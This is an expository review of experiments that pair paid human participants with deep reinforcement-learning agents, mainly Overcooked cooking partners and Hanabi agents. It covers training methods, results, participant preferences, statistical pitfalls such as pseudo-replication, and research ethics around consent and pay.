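# Experiments that place people alongside deep reinforcement-learning agents

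## What these experiments are and how they are run

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to favour actions that bring higher rewards. In deep RL, the agent is a neural network, an adjustable function that turns observations into a choice of action. Since about 2019, researchers have put such agents into games with paid human participants and recorded how well the participants did, how they behaved and what they thought of the experience.

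The agents are either co-players or mechanism designers. A co-player plays the game alongside the participant, as a partner or a rival. A mechanism designer sets the rules people play under, such as how much tax each person pays or how a shared fund is returned to its contributors, but does not play the game itself. A mechanism designer that acts on the group round by round is a social planner. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes much the same distinction between an "individual perspective", which is about making one agent better at cooperating, and a "planner perspective", which is about raising the welfare of a whole population through policies and institutions.

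### Games and mechanisms

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. Suppose two players each choose left or right without speaking, and both get 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't. Their interests are the same, so the only difficulty is guessing what the other will do. An agent trained by self-play (with copies of itself) may learn to always choose left and score 1 every time in training, but it will score 0 when paired with a person who chooses right.

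Social dilemmas are difficult for a different reason, which is that each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if everyone cooperates. The standard laboratory version is the public goods game. Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017), in *Conducting interactive experiments online*, gave each of four people 20 points a round and let them decide how many to contribute to a group project. The software multiplied the total by 1.6 and split it equally. If all four contribute everything, the 80 points become 128 and each player gets 32. If one player keeps her 20 while the others contribute everything, the 60 points become 96 and each player gets 24, which leaves her with 44. Each point returns only 0.4 points (1.6 divided by 4) to the player who contributes it, whatever the others do, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing. But if all four do that, they end up with 20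 points each instead of 32.

A mechanism is a rule that determines what players receive based on what they do, such as the equal split. If each player's share of the fund is instead proportional to her contribution, the dilemma disappears, because she gets back 1.6 points for every point she contributes, regardless of what the others do. A contribution of 20 points, for example, returns 32.

Economists have long worked out such rules by hand. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at 100, with a rival bidding 70, pays 70 whether she bids 100 or 80, and loses the painting if she bids 60, so she gains nothing by misstating its value to her. That argument holds for rational bidders, but Tacchetti and colleagues note that people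 look only a step or two ahead, weigh losses more heavily than gains, respond to how a choice is framed, and may prefer an equal split even where contributions were unequal.

### Why most studies used only simulated players

Most research on cooperation with RL in these years involved no people, and speed is a good part of the reason. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, report that CoGrid, their library for building simple grid-world games, runs up to 5.6 million steps a second on one graphics card. At that speed, an illustrative training run of a billion steps would take about three minutes, excluding the learning itself. A person playing at 60 steps a second would need about 4,600 hours, or more than 18,000 of the quarter-hour sessions that McDonald and Gonzalez ran with participants. At their base rate of $1.50 a session, that single run would cost roughly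 $28,000. Tacchetti and colleagues call training a planner with people directly involved "rarely feasible".

The field's history also played a part, because its famous successes were in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such zero-sum games have a strategy with a guaranteed worst case against any opponent, so an agent can in principle prepare for an unfamiliar human champion by practising against itself. Cooperation offers no such guarantee, as the left-or-right game shows. Dafoe and colleagues found that around 10–15% of multi-agent citations in machine learning and RL papers were to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers.

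Simulated players still have many uses. Researchers can measure how much a group earns, how evenly it shares the money and whether it exhausts a common resource. They can then change one rule and run the same society again, which nobody can do with a real one. In one surprising result cited by Tacchetti and colleagues, "silly rules", norms with no evident purpose, helped simulated agents learn to comply with norms in general.

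But all of this depends on how the simulated players behave, which someone had to decide, if only by choosing their reward. Leaving people out might only make the results less precise. Human groups could earn a bit less than simulated ones, for example, while the better agent or rule remained better. The loss is more serious if the ranking changes. Simulation may also be unable to answer some questions, since a program that maximises its own return has no opinion of its partner and does not resent being taxed.

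The 2020 agenda by Dafoe and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, argued for including people in research on AI agents. They noted that self-driving cars that coped well with one another had struggled with human drivers who inch forward at junctions. They expected research on mixed groups of people and machines to draw heavily on social psychology, sociology and behavioural economics. They also suggested that people might state what an institution should achieve and leave its design to an AI agent. They reported no experiments on people and described the agenda as a bet on where useful work lay.

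### From training to test

Researchers usually begin by deciding whether to train the agent on human data. If they do, they can record people playing the game, train a neural network to reproduce their choices, and let the agent practise on this imitation model. But the recorded people were playing under an older mechanism, as Tacchetti and colleagues point out. A designer needs a good model of people to find a better mechanism, but needs that better mechanism to collect the behaviour the model should copy. Researchers can instead train the agent without human data, through self-play or with simulated players that pursue only their own return. This is cheaper, but the agent then doesn't encounter human behaviour until the test.

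Either way, the training happens in simulation. The researchers then stop the agent from learning further, so that every participant meets the same co-player or rule. They recruit new people online, pay them partly by results, and record their scores, individual choices and opinions.

In one such study, McDonald and Gonzalez trained an agent by self-play in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, until it delivered 7.5 dishes a round with a copy of itself. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, they recruited 29 people to play 20 rounds with the frozen agent and 40 to play with one another. Participants signed a consent form, read instructions, played, and filled in a questionnaire about their partner. After the researchers removed people who were almost entirely inactive or had left the page, 23 people who played with the agent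 and 18 human pairs remained.

The human pairs improved steadily. The pairs of person and agent did not, and they delivered far fewer dishes than two copies of the agent. From the scores alone one would guess that people playing with the agent had learned nothing. The record of individual actions looks different: over the rounds, participants took over a growing share of the deliveries while the total stayed flat. (McDonald and Gonzalez offer the study as a demonstration of their software, and they recruited the two sets of people separately instead of dividing one pool at random, so the comparison between them is a loose one.)

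People's opinions of an agent can also differ from its scores. *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment, also in Overcooked, in which participants rated one agent higher than another even though it completed fewer rounds successfully with them. The higher-rated agent also bumped into them less.

### Comparing conditions and counting observations

To compare two agents, or two tax schedules, researchers can use a between-participant design, in which each person is randomly assigned to one of them, or a within-participant design, in which each person meets both in turn. List (2025) explains in *The Experimentalist Looks Within* that a within-participant design can reveal a smaller effect with the same number of people, because each person serves as their own comparison. It also requires three extra assumptions: everyone stays to the end, behaviour does not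 change simply because time passes, and the effect of one condition does not carry over into the next.

List considers carry-over the hardest of these to rule out. In a social dilemma, four people who have watched their common fund collapse under one rule will be influenced by that experience when they play under the next. Researchers can vary the order so that half the groups meet each condition first. Arechar and colleagues instead had all their groups play ten rounds without punishment and then ten in which members could pay to reduce one another's earnings, so the effects of punishment and practice are hard to separate. Some questions, though, almost require a within-participant design. In the Democratic AI study, participants voted between two ways of sharing a fund, so they had to experience both first.

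Group play also makes it harder to decide what counts as one observation. In the public goods game, players see what the others paid in and respond to it. One free rider can lead the other three players to contribute less, which leaves the analyst with four low contributions that have a single cause. Arechar and colleagues found that what the group paid in strongly determined how much its members cooperated. Their online sample had 248 people in 62 groups, so the safe count of independent observations is 62.

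A standard formula gives the size of the loss. With *N* people in groups of *m*, and a correlation *ρ* between members of the same group, the data are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. If *ρ* is 0, the 248 participants count in full. At 0.5 they are worth about 99 and at 1 they are worth 62. Analysts who ignore this commit what *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* calls pseudo-replication, which inflates the sample and produces false positives. Repeated measurements of one person raise the same difficulty, as *Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization* warns in the setting of nutrition research. The 23 people who cooked with the agent of McDonald and Gonzalez produced 460 rounds, and still count as 23 people. They do at least count as 23, because a frozen agent carries nothing over from one participant to the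 next. The 36 people who cooked with each other count as 18 pairs.

### Recruitment, consent and pay

Online recruitment is fast and comparatively cheap. Arechar and colleagues ran the same 28-minute experiment in university laboratories and on Mechanical Turk. People earned an average of $20.02 in the laboratories and $6.69 on Mechanical Turk, the latter including a fixed fee of $1. Without punishment, the online participants contributed more than the laboratory ones, but contributions fell at a similar rate in both groups.

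The main weakness of running these experiments online is that participants drop out. If someone leaves because of a bad connection, this only wastes money, since the researchers still have to pay the rest of the group. It is a much bigger problem if people quit because of what happened in the game, since a rule that drives away everyone who dislikes it will look popular among those who remain. Arechar and colleagues concluded that participants in their own experiment most likely dropped out for reasons outside the game, but this may not hold for other games.

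Psychologists have established customs for ethics review and consent, but AI researchers mostly began running human experiments without them. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to read recent years' papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. About 9% of the papers had collected new data from people. Of those, 25.8% reported an independent ethics review, 17.5% reported consent and 24.6% reported paying participants. The rate of reported ethics review was 53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI. These figures cover only what the papers reported, and some researchers surely obtained consent without mentioning it. McKee presents the count as exploratory.

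McKee, who works at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2020 agenda, recommends independent review before any data collection, consent in plain language, freedom to withdraw without losing pay, and rates based on a living wage. He also asks researchers to avoid deception where they can and to explain it afterwards where they can't. These issues arise even in ordinary studies. McDonald and Gonzalez had approval from their university's review board and obtained consent, but their base pay works out at $6 an hour, with a bonus that could at most double it. Participants who were about to play with the agent first saw a simulated waiting room, as if the software were looking for a partner, and were later asked whether that partner had been a human or an AI.

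### Software

Economists have had tools for group experiments for years. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) lists z-Tree, oTree, Empirica and LIONESS Lab, which handle rounds, roles and payoffs. These tools suit games in which people type in a number and wait. The games used to train RL agents are often more like video games. Their code is mostly in Python, while web browsers run JavaScript. If the game runs on a distant server, each key press must travel there and back before anything moves on the participant's screen.

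Recent packages deal with this delay in different ways. NiceWebRL, built by Carvalho and colleagues, computes the result of every action the participant could take next and sends all the results to the browser in advance. The Multi-User Gymnasium, which McDonald and Gonzalez released together with CoGrid, can run the Python game in the browser. With several human players, each browser predicts that the other players will repeat their last actions and continues the game. If the prediction is wrong, the browser returns to the last confirmed moment and replays the game with the correct actions, usually too quickly for the player to notice much. *SHARPIE* (2025) describes a framework for experiments with people and RL agents. According to McDonald and Gonzalez, it covers more kinds of interaction but does not compensate for network delay.

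The Multi-User Gymnasium does not yet have text chat, so people and agents can communicate only through their moves. McDonald and Gonzalez modelled it on an earlier program that let participants play only one game, the browser version of Overcooked.

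## The Overcooked studies of learned cooking partners

In 2019 Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of agents to play capture the flag, in which two teams try to take each other's flag, in a world built on the video game Quake. The agents had practised only among themselves, yet they did well in teams with people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, doubted that practice within a population prepares an agent for human partners in general, because a team can win at capture the flag through one very good member, whether or not the members coordinate. They wanted a game without opponents in which skill alone would not be enough, so they built one based on the video game Overcooked.

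### The kitchen

Two players cook in a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, so this is a common-payoff game. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with what is in front of them. Each player can hold one item at a time, and the two cannot talk.

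The cooking is easy, and the difficulty comes from having another cook in the room. Carroll and colleagues drew five kitchens, which most later studies have reused:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Coordination Ring is a loop. Both cooks can walk clockwise or both anticlockwise, but if they choose differently they block each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a complete kitchen of their own. One has the onions close to the pots and the other has the serving counter close to them, so the pair does best by specialising.
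- Forced Coordination puts a counter between the cooks. One can reach the onions and dishes and the other can reach the pots, so neither can make a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter. Carrying onions all the way round works, but passing them across the counter is faster.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study how agents work with partners they did not train with.

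### Why self-play fails with people

Carroll and colleagues explain the problem with two small games. In the competitive one, an agent chooses the move that gets it 3 points against the best reply, and it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative one, it chooses the move that leads to 8 points if its partner also plays well, but if the partner blunders, both get 1, the worst possible result. Agents that train together can also settle on private codes. In the card game Hanabi, agents learned to use a hint about colour to signal that the newest card was playable, which no person would guess.

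To prepare an agent to play with people, the researchers first recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained an imitation model on each half by behavioural cloning, which means learning to predict the recorded player's next action. The models sometimes walked into each other and got stuck, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck model take a random action.

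The researchers then used RL to train a new agent to score as much as possible with one of the two imitation models as its partner, a method now known as behavioural cloning play. They kept the other model, the "human proxy", for testing. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another within a small population.

The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. With the human proxy, they scored much lower and struggled to match a plain imitation model playing in their place. The agent trained with an imitation model did much better with the proxy.

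Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk, each of whom played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with an imitation model outscored both rivals in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. In some kitchens it did better with people than people did with each other. The differences were statistically significant (p = .01 against self-play and p < .01 against the population agent), but the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the test has 224 degrees of freedom for error. That is too many for 60 people who each played with one agent, so the analysis must have counted games instead of people.

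The advantage was also smaller with people than with the proxy. The researchers' observations suggest that this was because people adapted to the self-play agent during a game, which the proxy could not do. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried its soup to the counter by the same path, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The simulation therefore overstated how badly a rigid agent would do. But people could not always make up for the rigidity. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

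An imitation model behaves more erratically than a self-play copy, so an agent that trains with one encounters a wider range of situations. This variety, rather than the model's resemblance to people, might explain the result. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training in a population should also have provided variety and had not helped, although their population had only three members. As a further test, they suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens, which another team eventually did.

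### Fictitious Co-Play, step by step

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a two-stage method that trains an agent with varied partners, without using recordings of human play.

In the first stage, the researchers trained 32 agents by self-play for a billion steps each. The agents differed only in the random numbers used to set up their networks, but this was enough to give them different habits, such as passing an oncoming cook on the left or on the right. The researchers kept three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that earned about half the final reward, and the finished one. This gave them 96 partners, ranging from useless to expert. The earlier versions required no extra training because they were saved along the way.

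In the second stage they froze all 96 and trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. Because the partners no longer change, the new agent has to do all the adapting. It learns a best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most reward given how its partners behave. Its network has a memory of the game so far, which lets it adjust to its current partner.

Strouse and colleagues tested variants of the method with three kinds of partner not used in training: a human proxy like the one from 2019, a varied set of self-play agents, and untrained agents. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per 540-step game.

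| Held-out partner | Full method | Finished partners only | Finished partners only, with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the partners saved at earlier stages of training cut deliveries with the human proxy by more than half. Reducing the number of self-play agents had a smaller effect, and with only four agents, which gave 12 saved partners, the method still achieved 8.4 deliveries with the proxy. Training with 12 partners of mixed ability therefore produced a better cook than training with 32 experts. This makes sense because an agent that practises only with experts can always leave part of the job to its partner, whereas an agent paired with an untrained partner must make the soup itself and get around someone standing in the corridor.

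### What the 114 participants did and preferred

The researchers then recruited 114 people through the online research platform Prolific. Each played 20 one-minute games, with the agents and kitchens in random order, and earned 10 cents a soup on top of a base payment. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out to a little over three soups a game. After every second game, participants reported which of their last two partners they preferred, and how strongly.

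Pairs of a person and the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than any other pairs (p < 0.001 in every comparison). The version trained without the earlier stages did far worse with people too. Behavioural cloning play beat self-play, as it had in 2019. This time the analysis included a term for each participant to account for similarities between games by the same person.

Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to every alternative, although its lead over behavioural cloning play only just reached significance (p = 0.047). The two runners-up, behavioural cloning play and an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together, did not differ significantly in deliveries, but participants preferred behavioural cloning play (p = 0.003).

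Strouse and colleagues examined the recorded moves for an explanation. The Fictitious Co-Play agent spent about 35% of its time moving, more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that it was blocked less often. An agent could also move a lot by wandering, but participants' comments support the researchers' interpretation. One wrote that some partners went around them while others seemed to get "stuck" until the participant moved. People moved rarely. An agent trained only with fast, expert copies of itself has hardly ever encountered such a partner, whereas the Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with many slow ones.

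The choice of pots supported the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 (using both pots equally) to 1 (using only one), people scored 0.14 and the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 0.11. The other agents strongly favoured one pot.

Simulated partners would have been enough to identify the best agent in this study. Fictitious Co-Play came first with all three kinds of held-out partner and with people, and the earlier stages mattered with both simulated and human partners. Strouse and colleagues used the simulated tests to decide which agents to try with participants. But those tests could not have shown that people would prefer one of two agents with similar scores, or what people wanted from a partner. Some participants liked a partner that chose a job and stuck to it. Another, who was slower at getting around, wanted a partner who would let them hand over tomatoes and plates.

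### Why did the agent without human data win?

Oddly, the winner had never encountered a human move, while one of the losers had trained with a model of human play. The simplest explanation is that the model was poor. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues. That is roughly 20 minutes of play at the speed of the participants' games, and they set half of it aside to build the human proxy. The self-play partners, by comparison, trained for 32 billion steps in total.

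The shortage of data probably mattered, but there are reasons to doubt that it explains everything. Strouse and colleagues report that their imitation models performed comparably to the 2019 models and had the same weakness in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The agent trained with such a model still did better with people than one trained through self-play, so the recordings were of some use.

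The comparison also changed both the kind of training partner and the number of partners. Behavioural cloning play trained with one imitation model, while Fictitious Co-Play trained with 96 artificial partners. A pool of many imitation models, each copying a different person, might have beaten both. Strouse and colleagues mention simulations in which training with several imitation models made an agent more robust, and they suggest trying this with people. Neither team ran the direct test, which would vary the number of recorded games while keeping the number of partners fixed. The result shows that training with a large, varied pool of artificial partners can work better than training with a single, limited model of human play, but it does not show that human data are useless.

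More recordings might not have been enough. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that the 2019 imitation models, which were trained on the larger set of recordings, reproduced only a narrow part of what people do in the game.

### Partners who prefer tomatoes

Yu and colleagues also saw a gap in Fictitious Co-Play. Its pool includes partners that play badly, but all of them were trained for the game's reward, and people may want something else. They built a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where onion soup is quick to make and tomato soup takes a lot of extra walking. Every self-play agent learned to make onion soup. When a partner started a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent would add onions, which made the soup worthless.

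Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives the training partners preferences of their own. The hidden reward of a partner is

*R* = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*φ*ₘ,

where each *φ* records whether a certain event has happened, such as someone picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and each *w* is a randomly drawn weight. A large positive weight on tomatoes produces a partner that keeps fetching them. Each such partner trains alongside an agent that pursues the ordinary reward. The researchers then discard near-duplicates, add some partners trained on the ordinary reward, and train a best response to the whole pool of 36.

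They prove that any fixed way of playing is optimal under some hidden reward. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every way of playing optimal. An experiment is needed to show whether random weights produce anything like human preferences.

Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, about 12 for each of five kitchens. In the first part, the volunteers played however they liked and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, placing HSP first by a clear margin. In the second, the researchers asked them to score as high as possible. In a kitchen with several possible orders, HSP averaged 382.5 points, against 317 to 324 for its three rivals. In Distant Tomato, it correctly added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times a game, which none of the rivals ever did. This flexibility barely lowered its score when people made onion soup there, with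 HSP scoring 340.3 and Fictitious Co-Play 343.7.

In Counter Circuit, tests with very simple hand-written partners predicted the results with people better than tests with imitation models trained on recordings of people. With the imitation models, HSP scored about 107 and its closest rival, MEP, about 110, which suggested that hidden preferences had added nothing. MEP (maximum-entropy population-based training) resembles Fictitious Co-Play but adds a bonus for variety among the partners. With people, however, HSP scored significantly higher than all its rivals. It also beat MEP with the hand-written partners, by 107.5 to 88.9 with one that kept leaving onions on the counters and by 78.5 to 53.0 with one that did the same with dishes.

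Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, found evidence that people's habits vary as well as their tastes. The 25 participants followed several different conventions when they played Coordination Ring. They played with three other agents and with CoMeDi, which the researchers had trained with partners that had deliberately different conventions. Only CoMeDi beat the average score of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner, although with so few participants the result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.045).

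### Guessing what kind of partner one has

A pool contains only the partners that someone has trained. GAMMA, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead uses recorded games to train a generative model of how partners play. The model represents a player's style as a short list of numbers, and new numbers produce a new partner whose style lies somewhere among those in the recordings. The recordings can come from simulated agents alone or from both agents and people.

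*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, which starts in the same way but then sorts the styles into clusters. During training, the agent receives the cluster its partner comes from and learns a suitable response to each one. With a new person it has to guess. It starts with an equal weight on every cluster, uses each cluster to predict the person's next action, and updates the weights according to how well the predictions did:

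*v*ₖ ∝ *w*ₖ · exp(−*ηℓ*ₖ), then new *w*ₖ = (1 − *α*)*v*ₖ + *α*/*K*.

Here *ℓ*ₖ is the error of cluster *k*, *η* sets how strongly errors count, and *K* is the number of clusters. The first step shifts weight towards the clusters that predicted well. The second shares a fraction *α* of the total weight equally among all of them. In one kitchen there were 11 clusters and *α* was 0.4, so no cluster's weight could fall below about 0.036. The right cluster can therefore regain its weight quickly when, for example, someone who has been filling pots switches to delivering soup. When the researchers replaced a simulated partner halfway through a game, a version without the sharing step failed to adjust and lost points.

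The researchers tested TALENTS with 119 people in harder kitchens, with two recipes and a bonus for speed. Each participant played three four-minute games in one kitchen, one each with TALENTS, GAMMA and a plain best response to the pool. The researchers slowed the agents down because people managed only three or four actions a second in a game that runs at ten steps a second.

TALENTS scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and the plain best-response agent. Participants also rated it above the best-response agent for trust and team fluency, but not significantly above GAMMA. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The reported degrees of freedom imply that this left about 86 participants in the comparison of scores and 64 in the comparison of ratings, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference between the ratings of TALENTS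 and GAMMA.

### When people prefer the lower-scoring partner

In most of these studies, the agent that scored highest with people also received the best ratings. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found a clear exception in roughly the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed in 2019. They trained an agent only by self-play, in a new, randomly generated kitchen each time. Their generator can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, and they left the five standard ones out of training. A habit like always using the top pot is of little use when the kitchens vary this much.

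In simulation, the agent did better with unfamiliar partners than Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, a strong method that mixes random actions into the partner's play and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. Agents trained with those two methods had practiced in the standard kitchens, which the new agent had never seen. They scored zero on 100 newly generated kitchens.

Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent again outscored Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001), which supports the earlier suspicion that varied training can do much of what a human model was meant to do. But E3T, which had done worse than the new agent in simulation, scored higher than it with people. The two results are not fully comparable, because the simulation averaged over all five kitchens and people played in only two. Participants nevertheless rated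 the new agent as more adaptive, more consistent, less frustrating and more enjoyable. A version with some extra training in the test kitchen also received significantly better overall ratings than E3T.

The collision data help explain the mismatch. The new agent bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it gave way to people and followed their plans even when those plans were poor, which is pleasant for the person but bad for the score. Which agent is better therefore depends on whether one values the score, which counts only soup, or a good partner.

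Jha and colleagues had also tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partners by adding E3T's random actions to their own method, but the simulated score in the standard kitchens fell from about 131 to 28. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the earlier study, got the combination to work in 2026. They trained six self-play partners across many kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with this pool. They also trained the agent's network to predict the next state of the kitchen, which it can do well only by accounting for what the partner is about to do.

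The researchers paid 73 people to play one short game with each of six agents. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, with people and with human proxies. Participants also found it more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in their way, so this time higher scores came with better ratings. However, Zhang and colleagues did not include E3T, the agent that had scored best with people in the earlier study, so it is unclear whether the new agent would outscore it.

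They also checked whether the network's internal state contained information about the people it played with. They trained a simple classifier to identify from that state whether a simulated partner was an early, middle or late version, then applied the classifier to the games with people. The participants it labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the match was loose.

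Other recent studies have broadened the measures used and the make-up of teams. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a study in which 40 people played one-minute games and collisions per delivery served as a measure of failed coordination. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes a 30-person study that compared a new method with MEP and GAMMA in teams of one person and one agent and teams of two people and one agent.

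Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that the original game is inadequate for comparing methods of coordinating with unfamiliar partners. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so neither needs to tell the other anything. In one of their new kitchens, a player sees only the cells immediately around them, and the recipe changes.

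## Learned partners compared with rule-based ones in Hanabi and herding

The card game Hanabi also limits what each player can see. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand except their own and depend on the others for information about it.

### Hanabi and its conventions

In the two-player version, the pair tries to build five piles, one for each colour, each running from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards and each player holds five. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every card of that kind in the partner's hand. Players may not communicate in any other way. Discarding a card or playing a 5 restores a token, and three misplayed cards end the game. The score is the number of cards on the piles, up to 25, and both players share it, so Hanabi is a common-payoff game.

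Hints are scarce in Hanabi. A pair aiming for the perfect score of 25 can discard at most 17 cards before the deck runs out, so it gets at most 30 hints (8 at the start, 17 from discards and 5 from playing fives) for 25 cards. Fully identifying a card usually takes two hints, one for colour and one for number, although a single hint can cover several cards. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than it literally states. People commonly treat a hint about a newly drawn card as "play this now", and they usually discard the oldest card that nobody has hinted at.

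The private conventions that agents develop in training don't help them play with unfamiliar partners. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI research, learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired with each other.

Other-Play, a training method from 2020, uses the game's symmetry to discourage such private codes. Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so swapping red and blue throughout leaves the game unchanged. In training, the agent plays with a copy of itself that sees the colours relabelled at random. If the agent uses "red" to mean "play your newest card", its partner may see the hint as blue, and the code fails. Ordinary self-play maximises *J*(*π*, *π*), the expected score when strategy *π* is paired with an identical copy. Other-Play instead maximises the average of *J*(*π*, *φ*(*π*)) over all relabellings *φ*.

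In a smaller game that shows the effect, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, which works when they play with a copy of themselves but rarely with anyone else. Agents trained by Other-Play settle on the tenth, because it is the only lever they can still identify if the levers are relabelled.

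### What 29 players scored and preferred

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules that include common human conventions. Other-Play averaged 24.1 points when playing with copies of itself, and SmartBot averaged 23.0. Other-Play also had a stronger record with unfamiliar partners. It had averaged 22.5 with agents it had not trained with, and 15.8 with people in an earlier small test, where a self-play agent averaged 9.2. Pairs of people on a popular Hanabi website average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

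The researchers recruited 29 adults. They classed the 19 who rated their Hanabi experience at 6 or 7 out of 7 as experts and the other ten as novices, although some of the novices had rated themselves a 5. After a practice game, each participant played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which, and the researchers balanced the order. Participants rated 12 statements after each game and compared the two agents directly at the end.

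Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709), but they varied so much that a modest difference in either direction could easily go undetected in a sample of 29 people. One participant's total over three games was 57 points higher with SmartBot, while the participants with the next four largest gaps all did better with Other-Play.

The opinions were much clearer.

| What participants judged | After each game | Direct comparison at the end |
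|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Not asked | Favoured SmartBot |
| Trust | No significant effect | Favoured SmartBot |
| Understanding the agent's intentions | More experienced players rated Other-Play lower | Favoured SmartBot |
| Being understood by the agent | More experienced players rated Other-Play lower | Favoured SmartBot |
| Reliability | Varied with experience, not agent | Favoured SmartBot |
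| How well the agent played | Varied with experience, not agent | Favoured SmartBot |
| The agent's understanding of the game | Not asked | Favoured SmartBot |
| Teamwork, comfort with the agent, how well the team played | More experienced players rated Other-Play lower | Not asked |
| How well the participant played | Varied with experience, not agent | Not asked |
| Whether the game went well, the agent's contribution, the participant's confidence | No significant effect | Not asked |
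| Mental workload | Not asked | Split |

Three participants scored 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored a total of 70 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Participants were split on workload, but even this may count against Other-Play, because some found it undemanding only after they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

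Novices rated the learned and rule-based agents similarly after each game, and the dislike of the learned agent came mainly from experts. MIT's article *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* therefore overstates the result when it says people "consistently hated" playing with the learned agent. The size of the gap between experts and novices is uncertain, because the researchers' follow-up test has 85 degrees of freedom, which means it treats the 87 games, rather than the 29 people, as independent observations.

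Siu and colleagues suggest that experts recognise familiar situations and act on them, which doesn't work with a partner whose moves they cannot interpret. They also point out that Other-Play prepares an agent for partners trained in a similar way, whereas people often agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards. Relabelling colours also doesn't remove every private code. Some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card", which works whatever the colours are called.

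### Is learning itself the problem?

In a larger study by much of the same team, agents trained by Off-Belief Learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings, ahead of the rule-based agents. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) had 241 people each play four games with each of two agents, drawn from a set of eight. Three of the eight were versions of the Off-Belief agent. The most basic version relies only on what the hints literally establish, and the next assumes that its partner plays that way.

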